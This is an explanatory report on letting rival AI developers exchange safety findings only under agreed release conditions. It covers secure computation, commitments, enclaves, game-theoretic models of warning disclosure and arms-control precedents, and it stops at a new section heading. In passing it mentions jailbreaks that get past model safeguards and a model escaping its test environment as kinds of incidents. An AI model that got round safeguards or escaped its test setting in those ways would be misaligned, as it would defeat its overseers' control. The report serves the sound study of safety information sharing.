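# Using secure computation so rival AI developers can share safety findings on agreed conditions

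## What would be shared, between whom, and with which tools

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and a competitor would sometimes be safer if it knew the results. Under a proposed method called conditional disclosure, two rivals first agree on a yes-or-no rule, the release condition. Each then supplies its private information, which is released to the other only if the condition is met. A safety finding here means any evidence a developer holds about a dangerous capability, a failure or an incident in its own AI system. The counterpart is the other rival, whether a company or a state.

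The tools come from cryptography and hardware security, and most predate large AI models by decades. Cryptographers have worked on a simple version of the problem since 1982, when Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could learn which of them is richer without revealing how much money they have. No published account describes two rival AI developers using these tools to exchange safety findings, so any estimate of how well this would work has to rely on evidence from other fields and from trials with stand-in data.

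### What a rival gains from each kind of finding

The large American AI companies already sort their findings into types. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the members of this industry body signed in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats (people trying to steal or tamper with models) and "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. These categories suit a sharing agreement but are too coarse for working out what a rival would gain, because a test score and the method behind it both count as "capabilities" and are worth very different amounts to a competitor.

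*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper on unofficial dialogues between Americans and Chinese about AI risk, draws a more useful distinction between information about how to build a more capable system and information about how capable someone's system already is. It calls the spread of the first "proliferation" and the accidental release of the second "unintended capabilities disclosure".

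A test score belongs almost entirely to the second type. If a developer reveals that its unreleased model scored 85 out of 100 on a bioweapons test, a rival cannot build anything with that number, but it now knows roughly how good the model is at biology. Guest and Williams point out that if a developer merely lets slip that it has begun testing for some danger, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models are close to posing it. Ding argues in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) that even a warning that certifies only a hazard can signal progress to a rival.

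Elicitation techniques, which are methods for drawing out a model's capabilities, are probably the most valuable item on the list. A tester has to get a model's best performance to find out how much harm it could do, and a product team can use the same methods to improve its product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which raised performance on many tasks and later went into the standing instructions of some commercial models. The paper adds that the test itself can help a rival, since a developer who wants a dangerous capability can use the score to measure progress towards it.

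Sharing a vulnerability carries a different risk. Suppose a developer tells a rival about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The rival learns little about building models, but it can use the jailbreak to attack the developer's product until the developer fixes it. The rival can also check whether the jailbreak works on its own model. This risk is fairly ordinary between companies, and software firms have long experience with it. It is worse for states, because the vulnerable system may be running a power grid.

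Incidents are harder to classify. An incident is something that actually happened, such as a model escaping its test environment or a user getting dangerous help. Guest and Williams doubt that anyone could discuss a problem in an unreleased system without revealing something about the system's design and abilities. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as an incident before they could use a condition such as "release if both of us have had an incident." Bucknall and colleagues list a common definition of "AI incident" among the things that states might still usefully work out together.

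Some mitigations (fixes and safeguards) are among the safest things to share. Guest and Williams give methods for detecting anomalous behaviour as an example with little commercial spillover. Their standard example of the opposite is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes models better behaved and also much more useful. A rival can also infer from a sudden tightening of safeguards that the developer has built something it is worried about.

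These differences affect what a release condition can protect. Two parties can keep an elicitation method completely hidden while they decide whether to exchange it. But if the condition depends on a score, even a yes or no result narrows down what the score could be.

### Two companies and two states

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI piloted the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. It lists nine permitted uses for what a member receives, all concerning safety and security, including designing evaluations and planning for incidents. The Forum also built legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and keep the sharing within antitrust law. Companies like these can write contracts and sue if they catch a counterpart breaking one.

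It is debatable how much comfort that gives. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how inventors can show ideas to investors, describes legal protection of secrets as costly and uncertain, because the injured party must first notice the misuse and then prove it. If an engineer reads a rival's report and trains a slightly better model six months later, it is hard to see what the evidence would be. A court is more help against a plain lie, because a company that declares a false score leaves records that a judge can order it to produce.

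States have no court above them that can do this, but they do sometimes share safety technology. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent a nuclear weapon from being detonated without authorisation. Both countries gained from fewer accidental explosions, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. An AI safety finding often can't be explained without revealing something about the system it concerns.

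States also have more to lose from revealing how far along they are. A company fears that a competitor will speed up, while a government, according to Guest and Williams, has to worry that a rival will prepare countermeasures, target a weakness it has just learned about, or act more boldly because it is no longer guessing. States also have reason to distrust the tools. Two American companies might both accept a sealed processor made by Intel, but a Chinese ministry might not, and no proof about the software running on the chip would settle its doubts about the chip itself. Two companies in rival countries are probably in a position closer to that of states, since neither can rely on the courts in the other's country.

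### Developers A and B, and the perfect go-between

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each test their newest model for how much it helps with biological weapons, on a shared scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more dangerous help. Each writes a full report with the score, the elicitation methods and the safeguards that failed. They agree to exchange the reports only if both models scored at least 60. If a and b are the two scores, the release condition is:

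f(a, b) = 1 if a ≥ 60 and b ≥ 60, and f(a, b) = 0 otherwise.

If developer A scores 72 and developer B scores 65, they exchange reports. If B scores 41 instead, neither developer shares its report, and A should not be able to tell whether B scored 41 or 4.

The simplest solution would be an intermediary whom both developers trust completely and who can forget on demand, which no real person can do. The intermediary would take the two scores and the two reports, check the condition, hand over the reports if it is met, and then forget everything. An honest expert can keep quiet about B's report, but will still know what it says if A hires them a year later. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, stress that people cannot prove they have forgotten something, and that an ordinary computer program could be keeping a hidden copy. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate the problem with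 Pythagoras, who could hardly explain his theorem to someone and then demand that they forget it unless they paid.

Cryptographers use this imaginary intermediary as their standard of security. They call a protocol secure if an attacker can do no more damage against it than against the perfect intermediary. That is a very strong guarantee, but a protocol that meets it still has the intermediary's own two weaknesses. First, the intermediary accepts whatever the parties submit. If B's model scored 41 and B enters 65 with an invented report, B receives A's real one. Second, the intermediary cannot stop the parties from reasoning about its answer. A knows that its own score is 72, so A can infer from a refusal that B scored below 60.

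### Curious parties and cheating parties

Whether a protocol is secure also depends on how badly the participants behave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) uses the two standard categories. An honest-but-curious party follows every step of the protocol, but keeps all the messages it receives and tries to work out the other side's secrets from them. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by sending malformed messages. In the example, an honest-but-curious A runs the agreed software and then tries to extract b from the logs. A malicious A rewrites the software so that its messages make B's computer reveal b, or cuts the connection as soon as B's report has arrived.

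Protecting against parties that cheat generally takes more computing and communication than protecting against parties that are merely curious. Assuming mere curiosity may be defensible between two companies with a contract and a history of working together, but it seems reckless between hostile states. Cryptographers also study an intermediate case, a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Protocols for that case catch a cheater with some known probability. They are most useful where somebody can punish the cheater afterwards, so they suit companies under one law better than governments.

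These tools do not prevent a developer from lying about its score, because it can follow the protocol exactly and still enter a false number.

### The five tools

Secure multiparty computation and secure enclaves can each replace the intermediary entirely. Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and conditional disclosure of secrets have narrower uses, and designers often combine them with the first two.

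A **commitment** is the digital version of a sealed envelope. Developer A runs its score, together with a long random number, through a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, and sends B the short string it produces. Later A reveals the score and the random number, and B repeats the calculation to check that the string matches. This prevents B from reading the score early and A from changing it afterwards, but it does not guarantee that the score was true or that A will ever reveal it.

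A **zero-knowledge proof** lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A could prove to B that the number in its envelope is at least 60 without revealing whether it is 60 or 95. The proof shows that the statement holds for the data A used, but not that the data came from an honest test of the right model.

**Secure multiparty computation** (MPC) is the general solution to Yao's millionaires' problem. The parties' computers exchange scrambled messages and jointly calculate a result from everyone's private inputs. MPC guarantees that each party learns only its own output and whatever that output implies about the others' inputs. It does not guarantee that the inputs are true or that the output is harmless. With only two parties, it also cannot in general guarantee a fair exchange, in which neither side can take its own output and deny the other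 theirs.

MPC is also suited to comparisons, thresholds and exact matches, but not to open questions about free text, according to Duddu and He. Checking whether two models both scored at least 60 is easy, but checking whether two reports describe the same danger is very hard. That would require running a language model inside the cryptography, for which Duddu and He cite overheads of hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model as the intermediary instead, in a sealed environment that wipes its memory after each use. They concede that the guarantees would then rest on judgements about the model and its surroundings rather than on the mathematical proofs that cryptography provides.

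**Conditional disclosure of secrets** (CDS) is the tool whose name best matches the whole idea, but it guarantees less than the name suggests. *Comparing classical and quantum conditional disclosure of secrets* (Girish, May and colleagues, 2025) defines it with three people. Alice holds an input x and a secret s, Bob holds an input y, and Alice and Bob share some random bits. Each sends a single message to a referee. If f(x, y) = 1, the referee can recover s from the two messages, with at most a small probability of error. If f(x, y) = 0, the messages look almost exactly like ones someone could have made up without knowing s.

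CDS keeps the secret hidden unless the condition holds, but it does not guarantee that the inputs stay hidden. In this definition the referee knows x and y from the start, and *New lower bounds for CDS and $f$-routing* (2026) uses the same convention. If x and y were the scores of A and B, whoever was waiting for A's report would already know A's score. In *Graph-Theoretic Characterization of Noise Capacity of Conditional Disclosure of Secrets* (2025), the recipient starts without the inputs, but the security requirement still covers only the secret, so the messages may reveal the inputs.

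A **secure enclave**, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor. A and B would both read the source code of a small program that applies the condition, then load it into the enclave. Before sending its encrypted report, each side would ask for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running. In the steps Duddu and He describe, the verifier sends a fresh random number, the chip uses a hardware-protected key to sign that number together with a fingerprint of the program, and the verifier checks the signature. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old attestation.

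An enclave runs the agreed program unaltered and prevents the machine's owner from looking inside, provided that the manufacturer is trustworthy and the chip has no exploitable flaw. The chip may still leak information in other ways. Schlegel and Sun list published attacks that recovered secrets from the timing of memory operations and the pattern of memory access.

Enclaves are attractive because they can run ordinary software at close to normal speed and can delete what they received if the condition is not met. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined placed a model supplied by Anthropic and a set of biology questions supplied by the UK AI Safety Institute in the same enclave. The trial was designed to keep the model hidden from the institute and the questions hidden from Anthropic,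 and the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in place. However, the model, GPT-2, and the questions were already public, and Anthropic and the institute are not competitors.

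## Why safety warnings are withheld and what a condition changes

Cryptography can help only if developers are withholding safety findings that they would release on better terms. Two events in 2026 suggest that they are.

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash as a commitment to the details, which it promised to reveal after a fix.

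Anyone who read this warning also learned that Anthropic had a very capable model, and the page included benchmark scores as evidence. Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own programme of trusted access for cybersecurity, which had been running since February. Ding cautions that public records can't establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release plans. There is better evidence that rivals respond to progress in general. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

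In November Anthropic was much less forthcoming. It had let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

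Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement described in the assessment let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that might help its rivals move faster. METR could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

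The missing evidence matters because METR and Anthropic partly disagreed about Anthropic's models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR, which had read a private version of the risk report, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival developer would presumably like to know who was right, but the evidence it would need to judge might also help it catch up.

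### Who stays silent in Ding's model

Ding's paper models how this dilemma affects the supply of warnings between two laboratories, A and B. Laboratory A has run a safety evaluation, and only A knows whether it produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. B also doesn't know whether A's research has reached a milestone that puts A ahead, though B could still catch up if it has. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects but also occur in less advanced ones.

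If A has the evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning contains only proof that the danger is real, without benchmark scores like those in the Mythos announcement. Outside defenders respond to a warning by, for example, patching software, which makes an accident less likely. B sees whether A has published a warning, then either keeps to its schedule or accelerates, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. Acceleration makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both laboratories.

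A warning therefore gives B a reason to slow down and a reason to hurry. The confirmed danger makes haste riskier, but the warning also suggests that A is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. B accelerates if it thinks the probability that A is advanced is higher than a threshold u:

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

Here v_H is what B gains by accelerating when A is advanced, v_L is what B gains when A is not, c is the ordinary loss from accelerating, and h is the extra expected loss once B knows the danger is real.

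A weighs a benefit b from publishing, which includes its own protection from an accident and any outside reward, against a reporting cost k. That cost covers such things as independent validation and the removal of sensitive details, and it varies from case to case. A also loses something if B accelerates: K_H if A is advanced and K_L if it is not. Ding assumes that K_H is larger, since a laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose. If B responds to warnings by accelerating with probability x, A publishes only when

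k ≤ b − K_H·x if it is advanced, or k ≤ b − K_L·x if it is not.

Whenever there is any chance of pursuit, the advanced laboratory will tolerate less burden from reporting than a less advanced laboratory with the same evidence, so it stays silent more often. B knows this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a randomly chosen dangerous finding.

### The example in numbers

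Ding's worked example sets v_H = 10, v_L = 0 and c = h = 3, so u = 0.6. In the example, 70% of dangerous findings occur in advanced laboratories. Pursuit costs an advanced laboratory 3 and any other laboratory 1. Reporting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 12, and the benefit of publishing is b = 4.

In the model's equilibrium, B accelerates after 60.61% of warnings. At that rate, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves B indifferent between accelerating and staying on schedule. If B never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often, 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones, and B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, only 8% of advanced laboratories with a finding would publish, compared with 25% of the others. Advanced laboratories would then account for just 44% of warnings, and B would do better to stay on schedule.

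At this rate, an advanced laboratory publishes a warning if its reporting cost is below about 2.18, and a less advanced one does so if its cost is below about 3.39. If the reporting cost is 3 for both, only the less advanced laboratory publishes.

The warnings still slightly reduce the risk of an accident overall. Each warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points through better defence, but raises it by 4 points if B accelerates. B accelerates after 60.61% of warnings, so the average warning lowers the probability by about 0.58 points. Only 4.24% of all projects end in a warning, so the overall fall is 0.0244 percentage points.

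In Ding's model, rewarding laboratories for publishing helps only up to a point. If a larger reward raises b from 4 to 7, far more laboratories publish, but B accelerates after every warning and the accident probability rises by 0.0767 points. With no outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because an accident harms A too, and A would not accept the drawbacks of reporting unless the defensive benefit outweighed the added danger. This guarantee no longer holds if the people the pursuit endangers are outsiders whose losses A does not count.

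Ding then adds a second option, in which A sends its evidence to defenders confidentially, without B observing the report. Fewer defenders hear about the danger this way, so a confidential report cuts the accident probability by 2 points instead of 3, and A's benefit falls from 4 to 3.75.

| | Public warnings only | Public and confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a dangerous finding | 18.18% | 31.25% |
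| Other laboratories that report a dangerous finding | 28.28% | 32.64% |
| Chance that B accelerates after a public warning | 60.61% | 8.33% |
| Fall in accident probability, in percentage points | 0.0244 | 0.1593 |

Pursuit falls to 8.33% because advanced laboratories can now report confidentially instead of publicly. Without pursuit, going public is worth only 0.25 more to them than reporting confidentially, and pursuit lowers their payoff by 3. They would therefore all switch to the confidential channel if B pursued more than 0.25/3 of the time, or 8.33%. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories that were behind, and B would have no reason to pursue them. In the end, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially, and the rest still publish.

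By Ding's formula, more than four fifths of the total improvement comes from public warnings, which have become much less likely to set off a race, and the rest comes from the confidential reports. The channel also makes rewards safer, because if both kinds of report earn the same outside reward, a bigger reward no longer increases the rate of pursuit.

Ding chose the numbers behind these percentages as an illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts about real companies. The direction of the results is more robust. Ding shows that advanced laboratories still withhold more under a wider family of reporting costs, and that larger rewards still bring more pursuit when rivals have different acceleration costs.

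When rivals share findings with each other, the main difficulty is that B itself receives A's report. Ding's confidential channel reaches defenders, and B sees nothing that passes through it. Ding explicitly assumes that the channel never leaks when considering it on its own. The rule that both models must score at least 60 helps somewhat, because B then gets A's report only if B has found a comparable danger in its own model. In that case, learning that A has got that far probably spurs B less. Ding's model can't confirm this, because B has no findings of its own in it.

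### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Ding places *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) among earlier models that show how gaps in what racers can observe about one another affect their restraint and willingness to take risks. Those models take the gaps as given. Ding lets the laboratory with the evidence decide what its rival will see, which makes it possible to identify when a disclosure is likely to backfire.

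News that A is ahead provokes B only while B can still catch up. If A's lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage B from investing, and A would have a motive to advertise its progress. A close race is therefore more dangerous. Unfortunately, close competitors are also the most likely to have comparable findings to exchange.

Danger must also be linked closely enough to progress. If B can learn little from a dangerous finding about whether A is advanced, the confirmed hazard outweighs the competitive news and B keeps to its schedule. This might be true of a finding about an unusual failure in one product. B would almost certainly learn more about A's progress from evidence that a model can do a researcher's job, which is the kind of material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

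Even when a disclosure provokes B, the race becomes more dangerous only if B's pursuit adds more risk than the defenders remove. In Ding's example, if every laboratory had to publish every dangerous finding, B would not have to allow for laboratories choosing what to disclose. It would take each finding to mean a 70% chance of progress and would always accelerate. With the same accident figures as before, the probability of an accident would be 0.2 percentage points higher than if nobody could publish anything. Ding suggests pairing voluntary public warnings with compulsory records that an oversight body or outside evaluator keeps confidential.

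### Why silence doesn't always give the game away

Ding's result may seem odd to an economist, because a well-known argument suggests that people will disclose what they can prove. Suppose that several developers can prove how safe their models are, that proof costs nothing, that everybody knows they have it, and that all of them want to look safe. The developer with the safest model publishes its proof. Observers would then group the next safest developer with the less safe ones, so it publishes too. This continues until observers assume that any developer still silent has the least safe model. Economists call this unravelling, and Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published versions of the argument in 1981.

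It fails in several relevant situations. If outsiders aren't sure that a developer has any evidence, its silence may just mean it had nothing to report. Disclosure may also have large drawbacks for the developer. Both are true of laboratory A in Ding's model, and A would in any case like B to think it is behind. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, focus on another failure, in which a party could prove something to its advantage but would expose a weakness by doing so. A developer whose safety report contains its best elicitation methods is in a similar position.

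Their example is a territorial dispute. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of the territory, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. The following numbers are only for illustration. The territory is worth 100, and country 2 wins a war 60% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. War reduces country 1's payoff by 20 and country 2's by 10. Country 1 thinks there is a 40% chance that country 2's army is strong.

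A strong country 2 expects 50 from fighting (60 less the 10 it would lose in the war), so it will accept nothing less. A weak one will accept 20. If country 1 offers 50, it avoids war for certain and keeps 50. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when country 2 is weak and gets 20 from war when country 2 is strong, an average of 56. Country 1 therefore offers 20, and if country 2 is strong, it refuses, they fight, and 30 of the value is lost.

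There would be no problem if country 2 could let inspectors see only its army. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, explain that a strong country 2 would then prove its strength and country 1 would treat any refusal as a sign of weakness, so the argument for unravelling would hold.

Suppose country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 won't attack without knowing which, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. But inspectors who assess the army will also see where the weak point is. Country 1 would then offer 50 and also attack the weak point. If country 2 loses another 15 in that attack, it ends up with 35, which is worse than the 50 it expects from war. So a strong country 2 turns the inspectors away, just as a weak one might, and country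 1 can't tell which it faces.

Country 2 can fix this by admitting the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to hand over a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and not to attack the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 60 instead of 50, and country 1 gets 40 instead of 20. A weak country 2 gets 30 instead of 20, and country 1 gets a little less than before. Across both cases, country 1 averages 58 instead of 56, so it has a reason to accept the condition before it knows whether country 2 is strong or weak.

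The arrangement needs proof because a weak country 2 would otherwise claim to be strong and collect 60. It also needs the binding promise, since a strong country 2 would keep its gates shut without one.

### What a condition can achieve in theory

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this into a theorem about what they call commitment games. Each party submits a device, which could be a computer program, that determines what the party will do and whether it will disclose its private information. Both can depend on the devices the others submit. Under the equilibrium device, roughly speaking, I disclose my information to you and play my part in the agreed plan if you have submitted the agreed device too. Otherwise, I tell you nothing and punish you.

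The theorem describes every outcome that such devices can support in equilibrium, meaning that no party would gain by switching to another device. An outcome qualifies if it is feasible, meaning that some joint plan produces it, and if each party, knowing only its own information, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hurt it as much as possible. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the second requirement. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In earlier work by Françoise Forges, parties could make binding commitments but not verifiable disclosures, and could reach only those outcomes in which no party would gain by lying about itself.

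Withholding information from a party that cheats is part of the punishment. In the war example, country 1 does not attack because it does not know the weak point. A party that disclosed first and punished later would lose part of its threat, so unconditional disclosure supports fewer outcomes than conditional disclosure.

The 2022 version has a second example that looks more like a technology race. Two firms bid for a prize, the higher bidder wins, and both must pay what they bid. Each firm privately knows how much it values the prize, between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value and each bids half the square of it. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the firms bid 0.32 and 0.18. The winner gains 0.48, the loser loses 0.18, and the firms spend 0.5 in total on bids. With conditional disclosure, the firms could reveal their values to each other and agree that the one with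 the higher value will win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. Both would be better off. The firm with the lower value has an incentive to overstate it, so this agreement also depends on the firms proving their values.

The theorem identifies which outcomes are possible but doesn't guarantee that the parties will agree on one. Developers A and B might both prefer a release threshold of 60 to no exchange, but A would rather have 50 and B 70. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that parties may fail to cooperate because they disagree about which seemingly fair arrangement to choose.

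Each device's decision also depends on the other's, which is circular. A simple solution is for each device to cooperate only with an exact copy of the agreed design, but then two programs that behave identically may fail to cooperate because their code differs. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead construct a program that simulates what its counterpart would do. With some small probability ε, it discloses and cooperates regardless, which stops the programs from simulating each other forever. This makes it slightly exploitable, but a cheat can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

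### Proof and promises

Conditional disclosure isn't always needed. If country 2 could prove its strength while hiding its weak point, an ordinary voluntary proof would be enough, as DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in the 2022 version. Developers should probably try this first. For example, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a score is above 60 without revealing the elicitation methods. Conditions are most useful when the same information is both valuable and dangerous, as it would be if B could fix its own safeguards only by learning exactly how A had broken its safeguards.

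Both papers also assume that nobody can fake the evidence. In Ding's model, a warning proves that the hazard is real, and in a commitment game, a party can hide its type but can't pretend to be a different type. Real developers can enter false scores, and a release condition gives them a new reason to do so if a higher score releases a rival's report to them.

The assumption about promises is harder to satisfy. It is also easy to overlook, because "conditional disclosure" sounds as if the condition applies only to the disclosure. In the war example, country 2's condition concerns what country 1 will do after it learns the secret, whereas the rule that both scores must be at least 60 concerns only what the parties know beforehand. Once B has A's report, that rule does not stop B from using A's elicitation methods to improve a product or from starting its next training run earlier. A contract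 between companies can forbid both, though a breach is hard to prove. States may have no way to enforce such promises except by threatening to end the exchange.

Research on one-sided disclosure also suggests that the recipient's promise matters more than the discloser's. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations in which a party holding proof would rather not reveal everything, such as a worker whose employer would pay the bare minimum if it knew everything. In these situations, the party with the proof gains nothing from being able to commit in advance, and in some equilibria it does worse than if it had no proof to show. This fits the territorial dispute, where country 2 could still be attacked whatever it promised about its own openness.

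When the parties are computer programs, the usual way to let a rival check a promise about future behaviour is to show it the source code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or code may be impractical and may leave the parties with incompatible commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that a party's code may reveal the private information it was supposed to protect.

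DiGiovanni and Clifton sketch a possible way around this. AI agents would place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's code but could not act outside the box. The copies would report each device's decision, and the box would delete its contents if any copy tried to send out information that another agent's device had withheld. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that secure multiparty computation might help build such a box. They acknowledge that neither current institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and ability to commit that the theorem requires. Companies are especially difficult because their future conduct depends on managers, who can change their minds and cannot be copied into a box.

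In practice people fall back on ordinary promises of confidentiality, and in December a House of Commons committee offered one to Anthropic. The committee had asked for METR's unredacted report. In a letter of 4 December White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. Byrne conceded that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that the committee could still receive it in confidence, and asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December.

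## Sealed declarations opened in stages

A developer can commit to the contents of a document without revealing them. If Anthropic had sent the Commons committee a cryptographic hash of METR's unredacted report, the committee could not have read the report from the hash. If Anthropic later released the report, the committee could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it in the meantime. This technique, called a commitment, is the simplest of the tools, and arms-control researchers have studied how rivals might use it since at least 1990.

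A commitment relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used function SHA-256). The same input always gives the same string, and a change of one character gives a completely different one. With a long random number r, developer A's commitment to its score of 72 on the shared bioweapons test is

c = H(r, 72),

where H is the hash function.

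The random number r matters because there are only 101 possible scores. If A sent H(72) alone, B could instantly hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. If r is 256 bits long, B would have to try about 10⁷⁷ random numbers for every possible score.

To cheat by opening c as 41, A needs two different inputs with the same hash, called a collision. Finding one by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for a hash of n bits, or 2¹²⁸ for SHA-256, which is far more than any computer could make.

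### Opening one entry without the rest

If A hashes its whole log in one go, it can only open the whole log in one go. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, removes this restriction. Take a log with four entries, E₁ to E₄. A hashes each entry with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs until one string is left:

h₁ = H(r₁, E₁), and likewise for h₂, h₃ and h₄

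h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

A sends B only the root. To open the third entry, A later sends E₃, r₃, h₄ and h₁₂. B calculates h₃ from the entry and r₃, h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, and the root from h₁₂ and h₃₄. If the result matches the root A sent earlier, E₃ was in the log when A sent it.

B now has h₄ as well, so every entry needs its own random number. Without one, B could guess the contents of E₄ and check each guess against h₄. The proof stays short even for long logs, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. For a log of a million entries, A would send about twenty hashes.

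### From tank battalions to warhead lists

The physicist Garwin (1990), in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, proposed sealed declarations for the tanks, aircraft and other equipment that NATO and the Soviet bloc were negotiating to limit. He expected the treaty to cover about 60,000 items on each side. All military activity would have had to stop during a full count, and neither side wanted to give the other a daily map of its forces.

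Under Garwin's scheme, each battalion would send its headquarters a daily encrypted table of its equipment, and the other side would receive a copy. Inspectors would then choose a battalion. The inspected side would give them the readable table and the key, and the inspectors would encrypt the table to check that the result matched their copy. Garwin also suggested mixing in standard text and deleting every other character of the encrypted version. The shortened version would work like a hash, though less neatly. Inspectors could still use it to confirm a table, but nobody could recover the table from it, even with the key.

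Garwin paired the tables with numbered tags on the equipment. Without tags, inspectors would have to find more than 200 tanks to prove that a battalion had more than the 200 it declared, but with tags, finding one tank that isn't in the table is enough. If the first 23 items they come across are all in the table, they can be about 90% confident that the battalion's holdings are within 10% of what it declared.

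Garwin wrote the paper for a meeting of the US National Academy of Sciences' arms-control committee. Fifteen years later the committee applied the idea to nuclear warheads in the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005). The committee wanted to solve what it called a "chicken-and-egg" dilemma. Governments won't exchange detailed warhead lists until they trust each other, and they have little basis for trust until they exchange them. While they wait, they lose the chance to record which warheads each side is building and dismantling.

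The committee proposed that governments exchange sealed lists straight away, with one record for each warhead, and then open a few records at a time. A government would have to decide whether to lie before it knew which records the other side would pick.

The lists could consist of encrypted records or hashes. An encrypted record still contains the information, so someone who breaks the cipher decades later can read it. In the committee's example of a hash, a record has 2,048 bits, half of them random, and the hash has 160. For any possible warhead data, about 2⁸⁶⁴ values of the random half would produce the same hash, so even unlimited computing power couldn't reveal which data were real.

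Researchers have since produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, the hash function in that example. This kind of flaw would let a government prepare two versions of a record in advance and open whichever suited it, though it wouldn't help the other side read anything. The committee had earlier written that experts had noted no deficiency in SHA-1, but it also suggested joining the outputs of two or three hash functions in case one failed.

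It also noted that the number of sealed records reveals the number of warheads. A government that wanted to hide the total could add many dummy records.

Opening a small random sample can be surprisingly informative. If a fraction F of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

P = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ.

In the committee's example, a country declares four warheads on each of 500 missiles but secretly puts eight on 100 of them. Ten random inspections would have an 89% chance of catching the deception. If the inspectors started out 90% sure that the country was honest, ten clean inspections would make them about 99% sure. These figures assume that the inspectors can examine the missiles in person.

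### A list of North Korea's sites on one sheet of paper

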